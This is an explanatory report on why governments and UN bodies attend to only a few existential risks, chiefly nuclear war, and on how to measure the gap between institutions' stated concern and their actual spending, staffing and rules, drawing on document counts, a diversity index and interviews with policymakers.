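# Why governments attend to only a few existential risks, and how to measure the gap between what they say and what they do

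## What policy attention is and how it can differ from concern

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. Governments and international bodies talk about some of these far more than others. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of such risks. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other existential risks, and existential risk as a category, were rarely mentioned.

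Boyd and Wilson inferred that the other threats receive inadequate attention. They urged member states to take up artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions at the UN, much as states already do with nuclear war and near-Earth objects. The inference is plausible, but a count of mentions is not enough to support it. Nuclear war might deserve two-thirds of the mentions. A national ministry might also run a well-funded programme on a risk that UN documents hardly mention, while governments might do little about one that the documents mention constantly. Telling these possibilities apart requires definitions and an explanation of why governments have so little attention to give.

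### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", defined it in 2002 as covering any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined it in 2020 in terms of threats to humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, presents these alongside several competing definitions and concludes that the field has not settled on any of them.

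A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or damage worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the extreme end of this wider class. Researchers set its lower threshold variously at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, at the death of a tenth of the world's population, or at the death of a quarter together with severe disruption of food supply and other critical systems. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates. The upper figure exceeds the 10-million threshold but is hundreds of millions short of a tenth of the world's population. Even the 1918 influenza, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. A government's preparation for another Covid therefore counts as attention to a global catastrophic risk under the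 first definition but not the other two.

Policy attention is the limited time, text, staff and money that a government or international body gives to an issue. A risk's attention share is its portion of all the mentions, documents or money counted; nuclear war's share was 69% in Boyd and Wilson's count. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) summarises a 1971 panel in which the political scientist Karl Deutsch divided attention into six steps: recognising that something deserves a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying out the response, and learning from the result. An institution can take the early steps on a risk for decades without reaching the later ones.

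This report therefore distinguishes stated concern from actual concern. Stated concern is what an institution says about a risk in documents and speeches. Actual concern is what the institution is prepared to give up to reduce the risk, which outsiders have to infer from spending, staff, binding rules and completed work. Neither depends on how officials feel. If a health minister worries about pandemics while the ministry cuts its vaccine budget, the ministry's actual concern is low.

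### Why attention is scarce

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why attention is scarce in a 1971 essay. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention, just as a garden full of rabbits is short of lettuce. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reproduces the passage and Simon's corollary that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. Simon's example was a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and the other officials could read the extra messages.

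Simon concluded from this that a new unit in an organisation reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it sends out. By that standard, an office for catastrophic risks that mainly publishes reports makes the shortage of attention slightly worse, even if the reports are good.

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) extends Simon's point from individuals to governments. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics bombard American policymakers with material of very uneven quality, and the hard part is deciding what to ignore. A government can handle many issues at once as long as each stays with specialised committees and agencies, but Congress and the president can take up only a few at a time. The rest stay with the specialists, where errors build up until an issue returns to Congress and the president and policy has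 to change abruptly to catch up.

On this account, the severity of a problem does not determine the size of the response, because the threshold for action changes. A warning that would prompt a new programme in a quiet year may prompt no response when governments face many other problems. Much depends on which party holds power and on who mobilises. Governments also overreact to weak signals. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of the Bush administration's attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction.

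A companion article, Jones and Baumgartner's *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), puts the argument in a testable form. Suppose that officials watch a number of indicators of how the world is going (I₁, I₂ and so on), give each a weight (w₁, w₂ and so on) for its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy in line with the total:

change in policy = λ(w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ) + random error

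Here λ only converts the units of the index into the units of the decision. If there are enough indicators and no weight is much larger than the others, the central limit theorem implies that policy changes will follow a bell curve, with many moderate adjustments and almost no extreme ones. Jones and Baumgartner compared this prediction with annual percentage changes in United States budget categories from 1947 to 2003. The real distribution has many more very small changes than a bell curve, fewer moderate ones and far more extreme ones.

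In their explanation, officials give most indicators almost no weight and a few a great deal, and these weights can shift abruptly. Before the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came out, American policymakers had plenty of information pointing to abuse there but treated it as irrelevant. The photographs made the abuse vivid, which was enough to change the weight policymakers gave it.

The theory fits existential risks fairly well, since a catastrophe that has never happened produces few vivid signals. But Jones and Baumgartner built it on the ordinary business of government, and it predicts that most issues will get no attention most of the time. It doesn't explain why governments attend to nuclear war and not to volcanoes, so each case needs further explanation.

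### Concentration, consistency and proportion

Writers on neglected risks often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that attention is concentrated on a few risks. A count of attention shares, such as Boyd and Wilson's 69%, is enough to establish this.

Another claim is that governments' words and actions differ, with governments expressing more concern about a risk than they actually have or, less often noticed, less. To show this, a researcher needs to measure both what an institution says and what it does about the same risk. Whether attention is concentrated on a few risks doesn't matter here, because a government that ignores volcanoes in both its speeches and its budget is consistent.

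The claim that attention is out of proportion to the size of the risk is the hardest to support, because it needs an outside benchmark, such as expert ratings or forecasts, against which to call attention too small or too large. Boyd and Wilson make this kind of claim when they use the word "inadequate". Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, acknowledge that political science has no standard for the severity of social problems, and that people disagree about which conditions are problems at all. They work around this by studying all of a national government's policy areas together over long periods, assuming that thousands of unrelated changes in the world average out to a bell curve. They point out that this assumption fails for any single area, so their method can show that a government responds disproportionately in general,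 but not that it gives volcanoes too little attention.

Benchmarks for a single risk can differ widely. Sundaram and Mani report Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanic eruptions this century and contrast it with a figure of 1 in 6 from Cassidy and Mani, who argue that low estimates lead funders to neglect the hazard. Much of the difference arises because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. An official who cares only about extinction could use the first figure to defend a tiny volcano budget that a colleague using the second would call reckless. Critics have also faulted Ord's estimates as subjective, and Ord himself attaches significant uncertainty to them.

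Even if people agreed on how likely each risk is, they could still disagree about how much to spend on it. Money should go where it reduces risk, so a large risk with no known remedy may warrant less spending than a smaller one that a cheap measure would cut in half.

### What different kinds of evidence cost

Researchers can't observe concern directly, so they study the records institutions leave behind. Baumgartner and colleagues rank government activities by how difficult the decision is, meaning how much coordination and delay it involves and how many actors could veto it. A question in parliament needs one interested member. A congressional hearing takes planning, a law needs majorities, and a budget is the hardest of all. Their ranking leaves out interviews, speeches and staffing, but the same reasoning shows roughly where these belong. The table runs from easiest to hardest.

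| Evidence | What the institution gives up to produce it | Main weakness as evidence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | An hour of an official's time | The official's views may not be the institution's |
| Speeches | Some minutes on a crowded agenda | Almost any risk can earn a sentence |
| Documents | Drafting time, plus negotiation where states must agree on the text | Few people may read them |
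| Laws | Majorities, long delays and time for other bills | A law may come without money or enforcement |
| Staff | Years of salary, and people who could do other work | Job titles may not match the work |
| Budgets | Money that other programmes want | One sum can serve several purposes and outlast its reason |

The ranking of government acts by how hard they are to adopt can vary by country. An executive order takes one signature in the United States, whereas in Belgium the whole cabinet adopts it, so the same kind of act can be harder to adopt in Belgium.

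Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether government activities that take more effort are also harder to change, using 32 data series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. Their main measure, L-kurtosis, is about 0.123 for a bell curve and higher for a series that barely changes most of the time but occasionally jumps. Budget series scored between 0.43 and 0.64, while written questions in the Belgian parliament scored 0.23 and questions to Danish ministers 0.27. The pattern was less consistent in the middle of the ranking, where American statutes scored 0.25 and hearings in the House of Representatives scored 0.33, although a law is much harder to produce than a hearing. The data clearly separate budgets from the other activities but only loosely support the expected ranking among the rest.

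None of this tests whether governments are sincere. The case for treating a costly act as stronger evidence of concern than a speech is separate, and depends on which governments would do each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of governments willing to make sacrifices over a risk mention it in speeches, and that 60% of unwilling governments do too. A speech then raises the odds that a government is willing by a factor of 1.5 (90 divided by 60). If 40% of willing governments and 5% of unwilling ones fund a programme, finding a programme raises the odds by a factor of 8 (40 divided by 5).

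With the same numbers, silence is stronger evidence of indifference than the lack of a programme. If a government never mentions the risk, the odds that it is concerned fall to a quarter of what they were (10 divided by 40). If it has no programme, they fall only to nearly two-thirds (60 divided by 95). So although an easy act such as mentioning a risk is poor proof of concern, its absence can be decent evidence of indifference, at least where the institution had an obvious occasion to speak.

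Budgets can also lag behind concern, because of the same friction that makes them informative. Baumgartner and colleagues note that governments are slow to respond to new problems and then keep programmes going long after the problem has eased. Spending therefore reflects past as well as present concern. A small budget for a risk that officials have known about for fifty years suggests indifference much more strongly than the same budget for a risk they learned of two years ago.

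The UN offers an everyday example of how states' words can differ from their spending. Member states assign the UN its tasks by voting for mandates, and IISD's *Secretary-General Briefs Member States on UN80 Initiative* reports more than 3,600 for the Secretariat alone. According to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025), the UN system supported 27,000 meetings in 2024 and the Secretariat produced 1,100 reports, a fifth more than in 1990. Yet in 2025 the organisation was short of cash for at least the seventh year running, because not all of the 193 member states pay their compulsory dues in full or on time. Voting for a mandate requires very little of a delegation, while dues come out of the national treasury. Late payment does not prove indifference, since a state may have a budget crisis or an unrelated quarrel with the organisation. But anyone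 who judged members' commitment by the mandates alone would overrate it.

One in five UN reports gets fewer than 1,000 downloads, and Secretary-General António Guterres added that a download does not necessarily mean that anyone read the report. This limits what a count of UN documents can measure. A mention of a risk in a report is good evidence that someone wrote about it, but much weaker evidence that any government took note of it.

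## United Nations documents and the dominance of nuclear war

Boyd and Wilson found their 97 mentions in the UN Digital Library, which holds resolutions, reports, meeting records and speeches. They published the study in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. They described the search as systematic in a summary on the blog of Adapt Research, Boyd's consultancy, and quoted a complaint in *The Economist* that governments ignore "seemingly far-out risks".

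Ninety-seven mentions is a very small total for such a large library. A count of every document that refers to nuclear war would run into the thousands, given the Secretariat's many reports and the several resolutions on nuclear weapons that the General Assembly adopts every year. Boyd and Wilson were presumably counting only passages that present a threat as one to humanity's survival, or something close to it. Their 69% is therefore nuclear war's share of the UN's mentions of such threats, a much narrower measure than its share of the UN's attention to danger in general. UN bodies have written an enormous amount about climate change, for example, yet it can account for at most 30 of the 97 mentions, because those 30 include every threat other than nuclear war, plus existential risk as a category.

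### How concentrated the mentions are

An attention share describes one risk. To describe the whole distribution, researchers can borrow the inverse Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species and political scientists use to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different risks, then

effective number of risks = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

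If four risks each receive a quarter of the mentions, the result is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one of the four receives nearly all the mentions, the result is close to 1. The denominator is the probability that two mentions drawn at random, with replacement, concern the same risk.

Nuclear war's share is 67/97, or 0.691, and its square is 0.477. The other 30 mentions could divide in many ways, but the effective number hardly changes:

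| How the other 30 mentions divide | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of risks |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 on one other risk | 0.573 | 1.75 |
| Five each on six other risks | 0.493 | 2.03 |
| One each on 30 other risks | 0.480 | 2.08 |

This happens because squaring makes small shares tiny. A risk with a single mention adds about 0.0001 to the sum, so thirty of them add only about 0.003. UN documents could therefore name 31 existential risks and still have an effective number of about two.

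The index is much more sensitive to how the researcher draws the categories. Splitting the 67 nuclear mentions into 34 on deliberate war and 33 on accidental war would put the effective number between 3.0 and 4.1, even though the documents hadn't changed. Anyone comparing two collections therefore has to use the same list of risks for both. The index also doesn't show which risk is mentioned most, so UN documents that focused on volcanoes could score the same as ones that focused on nuclear war.

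### Whether few mentions mean inadequate attention

Boyd and Wilson's claim that the other risks get too little attention depends on their search having found most of the UN's work on them. There are several reasons to doubt that it did.

Differences in wording could easily account for part of nuclear war's lead, but are unlikely to account for all of it. A UN report on engineered pathogens may discuss "biosecurity" or "dual-use research" without using any words for extinction, and a keyword search would probably miss it. For nuclear war's share to be half (67 of 134) instead of 69%, the search would have to have missed 37 mentions of other risks and none of nuclear war. That is a lot for a systematic search to miss, and a search that missed so many would presumably have missed some mentions of nuclear war too.

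Counting mentions over decades also favours risks that diplomats could already discuss in the 1950s. As a hypothetical example, if the 67 nuclear mentions were spread evenly over the UN's first 75 years, they would average fewer than one a year. Ten mentions of artificial intelligence, all from the 2010s, would average one a year. Artificial intelligence would then have received slightly more attention than nuclear war in that decade, despite a far smaller total.

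The most serious problem is that governments can work on a risk without calling it existential. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studied rules rather than words, mapping the international arrangements for eight catastrophic hazards and two drivers of risk. Nuclear warfare, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical warfare all had clusters of dedicated regulation and action, although Kemp and Rhodes thought these rules were often of questionable effectiveness. They found mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of artificial intelligence, asteroid impacts, solar geoengineering, supervolcanic eruptions, inequality, unknown risks and many areas of ecological collapse.

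The CSER map supports Boyd and Wilson on three of the four risks that they want states to raise at the UN. Artificial intelligence, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions had few rules as well as few mentions. The fourth, synthetic biology, is a mixed case, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans its use to make weapons but does little about accidents in legitimate laboratories. The map also gives reason to doubt that few mentions generally mean little attention, because climate change and pandemics have at most 30 mentions between them and yet have treaties, agencies and annual conferences.

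The two studies appear to disagree about asteroids. Boyd and Wilson present existing efforts on near-Earth objects as a model for other risks, while Kemp and Rhodes list asteroid impacts among the gaps. Both can be right, because astronomers can search the sky and governments can share warnings without any treaty on who may deflect an asteroid or who pays if the attempt goes wrong.

One reason to examine the UN is that protection from global catastrophes requires international coordination. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that markets tend to undersupply global public goods, such as protection from a worldwide catastrophe, because whoever pays for them bears the cost while everyone benefits. Only governments and international agencies can coordinate the many interests involved, and most extreme risks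 have no coordinated global approach.

That argument applies to some risks more than others. If one country sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, it would change the climate of all the others, so a lack of international talks on geoengineering is itself a problem. A country can monitor its own volcanoes without a UN resolution, although keeping the world fed after a supervolcanic eruption would take a lot of cooperation. Boyd and Wilson also want governments to set priorities by both threat and tractability, and a count of mentions doesn't measure tractability. The count is still a good reason to look more closely at the risks with neither mentions nor rules.

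### Institutional legacy

The UN's history might explain the count if the severity of the risks does not. According to PreventionWeb's *Global governance and global catastrophic risks*, the UN was founded on the idea that states acting together could avoid another war on the scale of the Second World War. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. States have since added many other bodies and regular meetings. The Assembly's First Committee debates disarmament every autumn, and many of its resolutions on nuclear weapons return each year with small changes. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, hold a review conference roughly every five years. Each meeting produces statements, working papers, drafts and records, whether or not concern about nuclear war has grown since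 the last one.

Nuclear war already has a regular place on the UN's agenda, so diplomats who want to discuss it only have to attend the meetings. To get a new subject such as supervolcanoes discussed, a diplomat has to find a committee willing to take it, persuade other delegations to give up time for it, and do so again the following year.

Boyd and Wilson describe a similar problem inside national governments. Departments are busy with daily operations and each considers its own risks important. Threats that cut across departments often have no one accountable for them, and institutions are better at defending their processes than at examining them. The same reasoning applies to UN agencies with fixed mandates. It also partly explains why nuclear war in particular gets attention when most issues don't, which Jones and Baumgartner's theory leaves out.

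Institutional machinery can't fully explain the dominance of nuclear war. Climate change and pandemics also have plenty of it, including yearly climate conferences and the World Health Assembly, yet they account for few of the mentions. The nuclear documents differ because their drafters have long written in terms of human survival. In 1978, for example, the final document of the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament warned that humanity faced an unprecedented threat of self-extinction. Once a phrase like that is in an agreed text, later drafters can reuse it without negotiating it again. Health and climate officials usually write about deaths, costs and degrees of warming, so they can produce more documents without adding to a count of existential risk mentions.

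This explanation is plausible but untested. The single total of 67 is consistent with either legacy or diplomats' fear of war, but a count by year and type of document would help to distinguish them. If legacy is the cause, nuclear mentions should be steady over time and come mostly from recurring resolutions and scheduled meetings. If fear of war is the cause, they should cluster around crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the tensions of the early 1980s and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

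### Frequent mention and little study

Attention to nuclear war has been accompanied by action. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from more than 70,000 to fewer than 13,000, as a speaker quoted in Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) pointed out. But most of the reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow, so it is little evidence of what the UN achieved by mentioning nuclear war so often.

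The UN can commission its own research, but it has commissioned little on the effects of nuclear war. Before the current decade, its last study devoted to the wider effects of a nuclear war was the *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1988 after Assembly resolutions in 1985 and 1986. Global Issues also cites a comprehensive UN study of nuclear weapons from 1991, so the UN had not dropped the subject entirely. But for more than three decades, delegates kept warning about the consequences of nuclear war without asking for an up-to-date study of them.

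*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written with the research charity Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, explains that research on the effects of nuclear war began with explosions and fallout. Researchers later turned to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, cools the planet and ruins harvests. A nuclear winter could kill people in countries that no bomb had hit, which is why it matters for existential risk. Boyd and Wilson noted in 2021 that governments pursue nuclear disarmament but do not plan for nuclear winter. They also criticised the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk, for not mentioning global catastrophic or existential risks.

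In late 2024, 144 member states voted for a proposal to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The resolution asks the panel to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterwards and from local to planetary scale. The subjects include climate, radiation, public health, agriculture, ecosystems and the world economy. After nominations from member states and a public call, the Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They are to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

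Three nuclear-armed states voted against studying the effects of the weapons they own. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, an article from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, takes their opposition as proof that these governments know how devastating the weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out. That seems too strong, given how much research on the subject is already public. The article also suggests a simpler motive. It calls the study a useful tool for building support to end the era of nuclear weapons, and a government that relies on nuclear deterrence has an obvious reason to vote against such a tool, whatever it believes about the science.

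Remarks by the panel's deputy chair, the physician and atomic-bomb survivor Masao Tomonaga, may have added to that suspicion. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported him as saying that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". ("Hibakusha" is the Japanese word for survivors of the bombings.) One of the most useful questions the panel could investigate is whether nuclear war is an existential risk or only a global catastrophic one, and announcing the answer in advance will make it easier for the nuclear states to dismiss the panel's report.

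The panel has seven working groups, whose work includes reviewing existing papers, and Jiji Press reported that the full panel would meet every three months. On 30 April 2026 it held a consultation at UN headquarters in New York during the NPT review conference. *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, by the campaign group Human Rights Now, records that experts there cited research suggesting that even a limited nuclear exchange could reduce harvests and cause hunger far from the fighting. Participants asked the panel to combine climate science with epidemiology and economics, to include indigenous communities and younger researchers, and to stay in regular contact with outside experts. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a further session scheduled for 14 September in Geneva.

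The panel's calendar illustrates institutional legacy. Its chair, Ana María Cetto, addressed the First Committee in October 2025, and the consultation six months later took place alongside a conference that diplomats were already attending. A panel on supervolcanic eruptions would have had to attract its own audience. The panel is also adding to the stock of UN documents on nuclear war, so anyone who repeats Boyd and Wilson's search will find more nuclear mentions, some of the new ones accompanied by research.

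### Existential risk as a category

When Boyd and Wilson did their search, UN documents hardly ever discussed existential risks as a group. This began to change in September 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the UN's priorities for the next five years. In a summary for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, Boyd and Wilson noted that the report tied concern for future generations to existential risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Guterres wrote that nobody knows which extreme event will come next, and listed seven possibilities: another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, or a technology gone wrong. Not all of these threaten humanity's survival, but the list spreads attention far more evenly than the documents Boyd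 and Wilson had searched about a year earlier.

Covid-19 and outside advice stand out as influences on the report. Covid-19 was a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, and Guterres used it to argue for preparing for a range of global risks as well as the next pandemic. The forum post *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* explains that the UN asked Toby Ord to contribute as an expert. Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and urged international institutions to start addressing risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones.

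Guterres proposed a Futures Lab to assess how policies would affect future generations, a special envoy to speak for them, a global risk report every five years and an emergency platform for responding to complex crises. He also suggested that the UN's Trusteeship Council, whose original work on colonial territories had ended, could represent future generations. These proposals showed what the Secretary-General wanted, but left open what member states would accept or pay for.

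The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) took up the category next. It had earlier drawn up a list of 302 hazards with the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) identified ten of these that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and added climate change and artificial intelligence. The ten include volcanic gases and aerosols, deadly pandemics, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, harmful algal blooms, and nuclear weapons (with the nuclear winter that might follow their use). The inclusion of volcanic gases is notable because Boyd and Wilson had found volcanoes almost absent. UNDRR and the Science Council later commissioned a follow-up review.

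The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that promotes attention to such risks, funded the literature review and expert survey behind the 2023 UNDRR briefing. UNDRR contributed its name and some staff time, which is some evidence of the UN's concern, but weaker evidence than if the UN had paid for the work from its regular budget.

The category of existential risk is also vulnerable because it relies on a small circle of outside advocates. A foresight paper by the Government of Canada (2023) predicted that existential risks would be on the agenda of the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. It attributed this to the prominence of the idea's founders, endorsements from technology billionaires, the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to do the most good) and university research centres. But it also reported growing scepticism about the philosophy behind the idea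 and the motives of some supporters. The category has much less institutional support than nuclear disarmament, which has committees that will keep meeting even if particular advocates fall out of favour.

The Canadian prediction proved right. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, which declares in its opening paragraphs that humanity faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks". A text that member states have negotiated and adopted carries more weight than a report by the Secretary-General or a briefing by a UN office, because any delegation could have objected to the phrase. The leaders also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, an idea from *Our Common Agenda*. But neither text is legally binding, and a general reference to existential risks does not commit any government to act on a particular one. A new search of the Digital Library would make the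 category look less neglected than it did in 2020, even if no member state had spent more on reducing the risks.

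## What officials say in interviews about neglected risks

Governments accepted the term "existential risks" in the Pact for the Future, but the pact doesn't show whether the officials who work on such risks are worried, or what stops them from doing more. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, put these questions to 16 people whose jobs involved the governance of artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Some were civil servants at the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others worked in civil society groups and business.

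Nathan and Hyams, both at the University of Warwick, first approached people they trusted and relevant organisations, then asked them for further names, which gave them access to some very senior officials. Between late 2019 and the end of 2020, they interviewed each person for 30 to 80 minutes about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current arrangements deal with them, and what gets in the way. Some interviewees did not work directly on catastrophic risks.

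The researchers tagged passages in the transcripts with labels, known as codes, which they revised as they read and then grouped into themes. They put the code "disaster as motivator", for example, under "reactiveness", which went under "scepticism". This method is good for finding views that the researchers hadn't expected. But it involves a lot of judgement, so another pair of researchers might have sorted the same transcripts differently.

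### Four themes

The first theme was scepticism among interviewees in both fields that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several interviewees thought that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser feared that the world would treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before 11 September 2001, and see the need to prepare only when it was too late.

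Nathan and Hyams grouped remarks about power under "realism", such as that governments put their own citizens first and that UN bodies depend on member states for their mandates and money. Interviewees didn't think these constraints decided everything, but those who dealt with specific problems every day tended to distrust grand designs. One said that turf battles and mission creep would defeat any "lovely system".

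Many interviewees were more hopeful about influence, and believed that individuals could make a difference, especially by shaping how people talk about a subject before political positions harden. One thought that conversations with people who might later advise sovereign wealth funds could be the most influential part of the job.

Interviewees also hoped that risks could be governed outside government, through codes of conduct, technical standards, research funders and investors. But the director of one non-governmental organisation warned that strict rules in one country might send businesses to another.

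Nathan and Hyams then sorted the obstacles and opportunities into three levels, following an earlier study of climate policy:

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | No new ones named | Individual action; help for non-governmental organisations |
| Organisational | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; neglected topics | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reform |
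| Societal | Economic and strategic competition | None listed |

Language and momentum are on both sides because each can help or hinder. Momentum tends to protect an established programme from cuts, but it also makes it harder for a new subject to get in.

### Explanations for neglect

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned short-term incentives. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding, partly because emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. A civil servant at an intergovernmental body said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have no incentive to look at risk, because they respond to member states' mandates and the 24-hour news cycle. Elections also lead politicians to focus on the short term.

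The same civil servant described rivalry between agencies, with international officials watching "nasty institutional competitors" who might win a bigger budget or mandate.

Others put more weight on lack of time. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. More recently, García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, described meetings with UK parliamentarians in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Members of Parliament (MPs) typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Hardly anyone had time to research artificial intelligence.

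Some topics are also nobody's responsibility, and Nathan and Hyams concluded that catastrophic risks often end up this way almost by accident. Boyd and Wilson proposed a central, apolitical body to coordinate work on these risks in New Zealand. Yet the interviewees didn't suggest new institutions of this kind unprompted. They may have thought them unrealistic or preferred reforms that left their own institutions alone.

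Finally, officials lack a shared vocabulary. The UN health security lead gave the example of a health ministry that asks the treasury to fund "preparedness". The treasury asks what that means and what return it will get, and the ministry has no standard definition to offer.

Only some of these explanations help show why governments attend to some catastrophic risks and not others. Short-term incentives and lack of time affect every distant threat, so they can't explain why UN documents dwell on nuclear war. Ownership and vocabulary vary by risk, and nuclear war has far more of both than supervolcanic eruptions do. Rivalry may widen the difference if agencies compete for subjects that already have money and ignore the rest. But having an owner isn't enough, because health officials backed by the World Health Organization were still struggling to explain preparedness to finance ministries in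 2020.

### The argument over the label

The interviewees disagreed about whether to replace the term "global catastrophic risk" or keep using it until it sounded normal. One said that it "scares" senior leaders and would seem "too far out" to officials who manage risks, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general about working on catastrophic and existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Both evidently thought that the label put people off in 2020.

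Nathan and Hyams suggest that the best terms for describing a neglected risk depend on why officials neglect it. If they neglect it by accident, familiar terms such as "risk assessment" are more likely to persuade them. If military or economic competition is the obstacle, reform needs support from the public and from politicians, and a more dramatic label may help to win it.

García Martínez reports that between late 2024 and May 2025 ControlAI briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians and asked them to support a campaign that described artificial intelligence as an extinction risk and called for regulation. One in three agreed, although people had told the group that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. This is better evidence than an official's guess about what others will tolerate, because the parliamentarians had to take a public position. Still, a campaign group was reporting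 its own success, and those who agreed to a briefing were probably more open to the message than those who didn't. Nobody tested whether a milder statement might have won more support from a comparable group. The messenger also mattered, because García Martínez didn't simply assert that artificial intelligence could cause extinction but showed parliamentarians a 2023 warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies.

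The label has since become easier to use in American politics, at least for artificial intelligence. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) described growing calls for regulation after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction. But Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), so the interviewee who wanted to talk to a four-star general may still find it difficult.

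### Private worry and public silence

Interviews can capture what officials think but don't put in writing. An official's private concern about a risk is separate from the institution's stated and actual concern, but it can lead to action that doesn't mention the risk. A count of documents will miss such action.

The clearest evidence comes from interviews about climate change. In 2016 Rebecca Willis interviewed 14 current and former British MPs for *How Members of Parliament understand and respond to climate change*. To protect their identities, she combined the interviews into four composite characters, using only the MPs' own words. "David" spoke out about climate change and thought colleagues saw him as a "freak". "Paul", a composite of four MPs, called the subject "toxic". He argued for better public transport without mentioning carbon emissions, because he expected colleagues to roll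 their eyes. A 2017 article on the blog of the think tank Green Alliance described an MP who was privately very concerned but had chosen not to publicise this.

A researcher who searched Paul's transport speeches for climate change would find nothing and might conclude that he didn't care. This weakens the earlier argument that silence is decent evidence of indifference. That argument used invented figures in which 10% of willing governments and 40% of unwilling ones stay silent about a risk, so silence cuts the odds that a government is willing to a quarter of their previous value. If the label is politically damaging enough to keep 30% of willing governments silent, the odds fall only to three-quarters of that value (30 divided by 40), and an outsider learns very little from the silence.

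Spending can also make politicians seem more concerned about a risk than they are. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees helped an aide to a member of Congress change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research relevant to a catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member didn't really care about or understand the issue. Anyone who saw only the spending would probably have credited the member with the aide's concern. Congress still gave up the money, but the spending is a poor guide to what Congress would do if the aide left.

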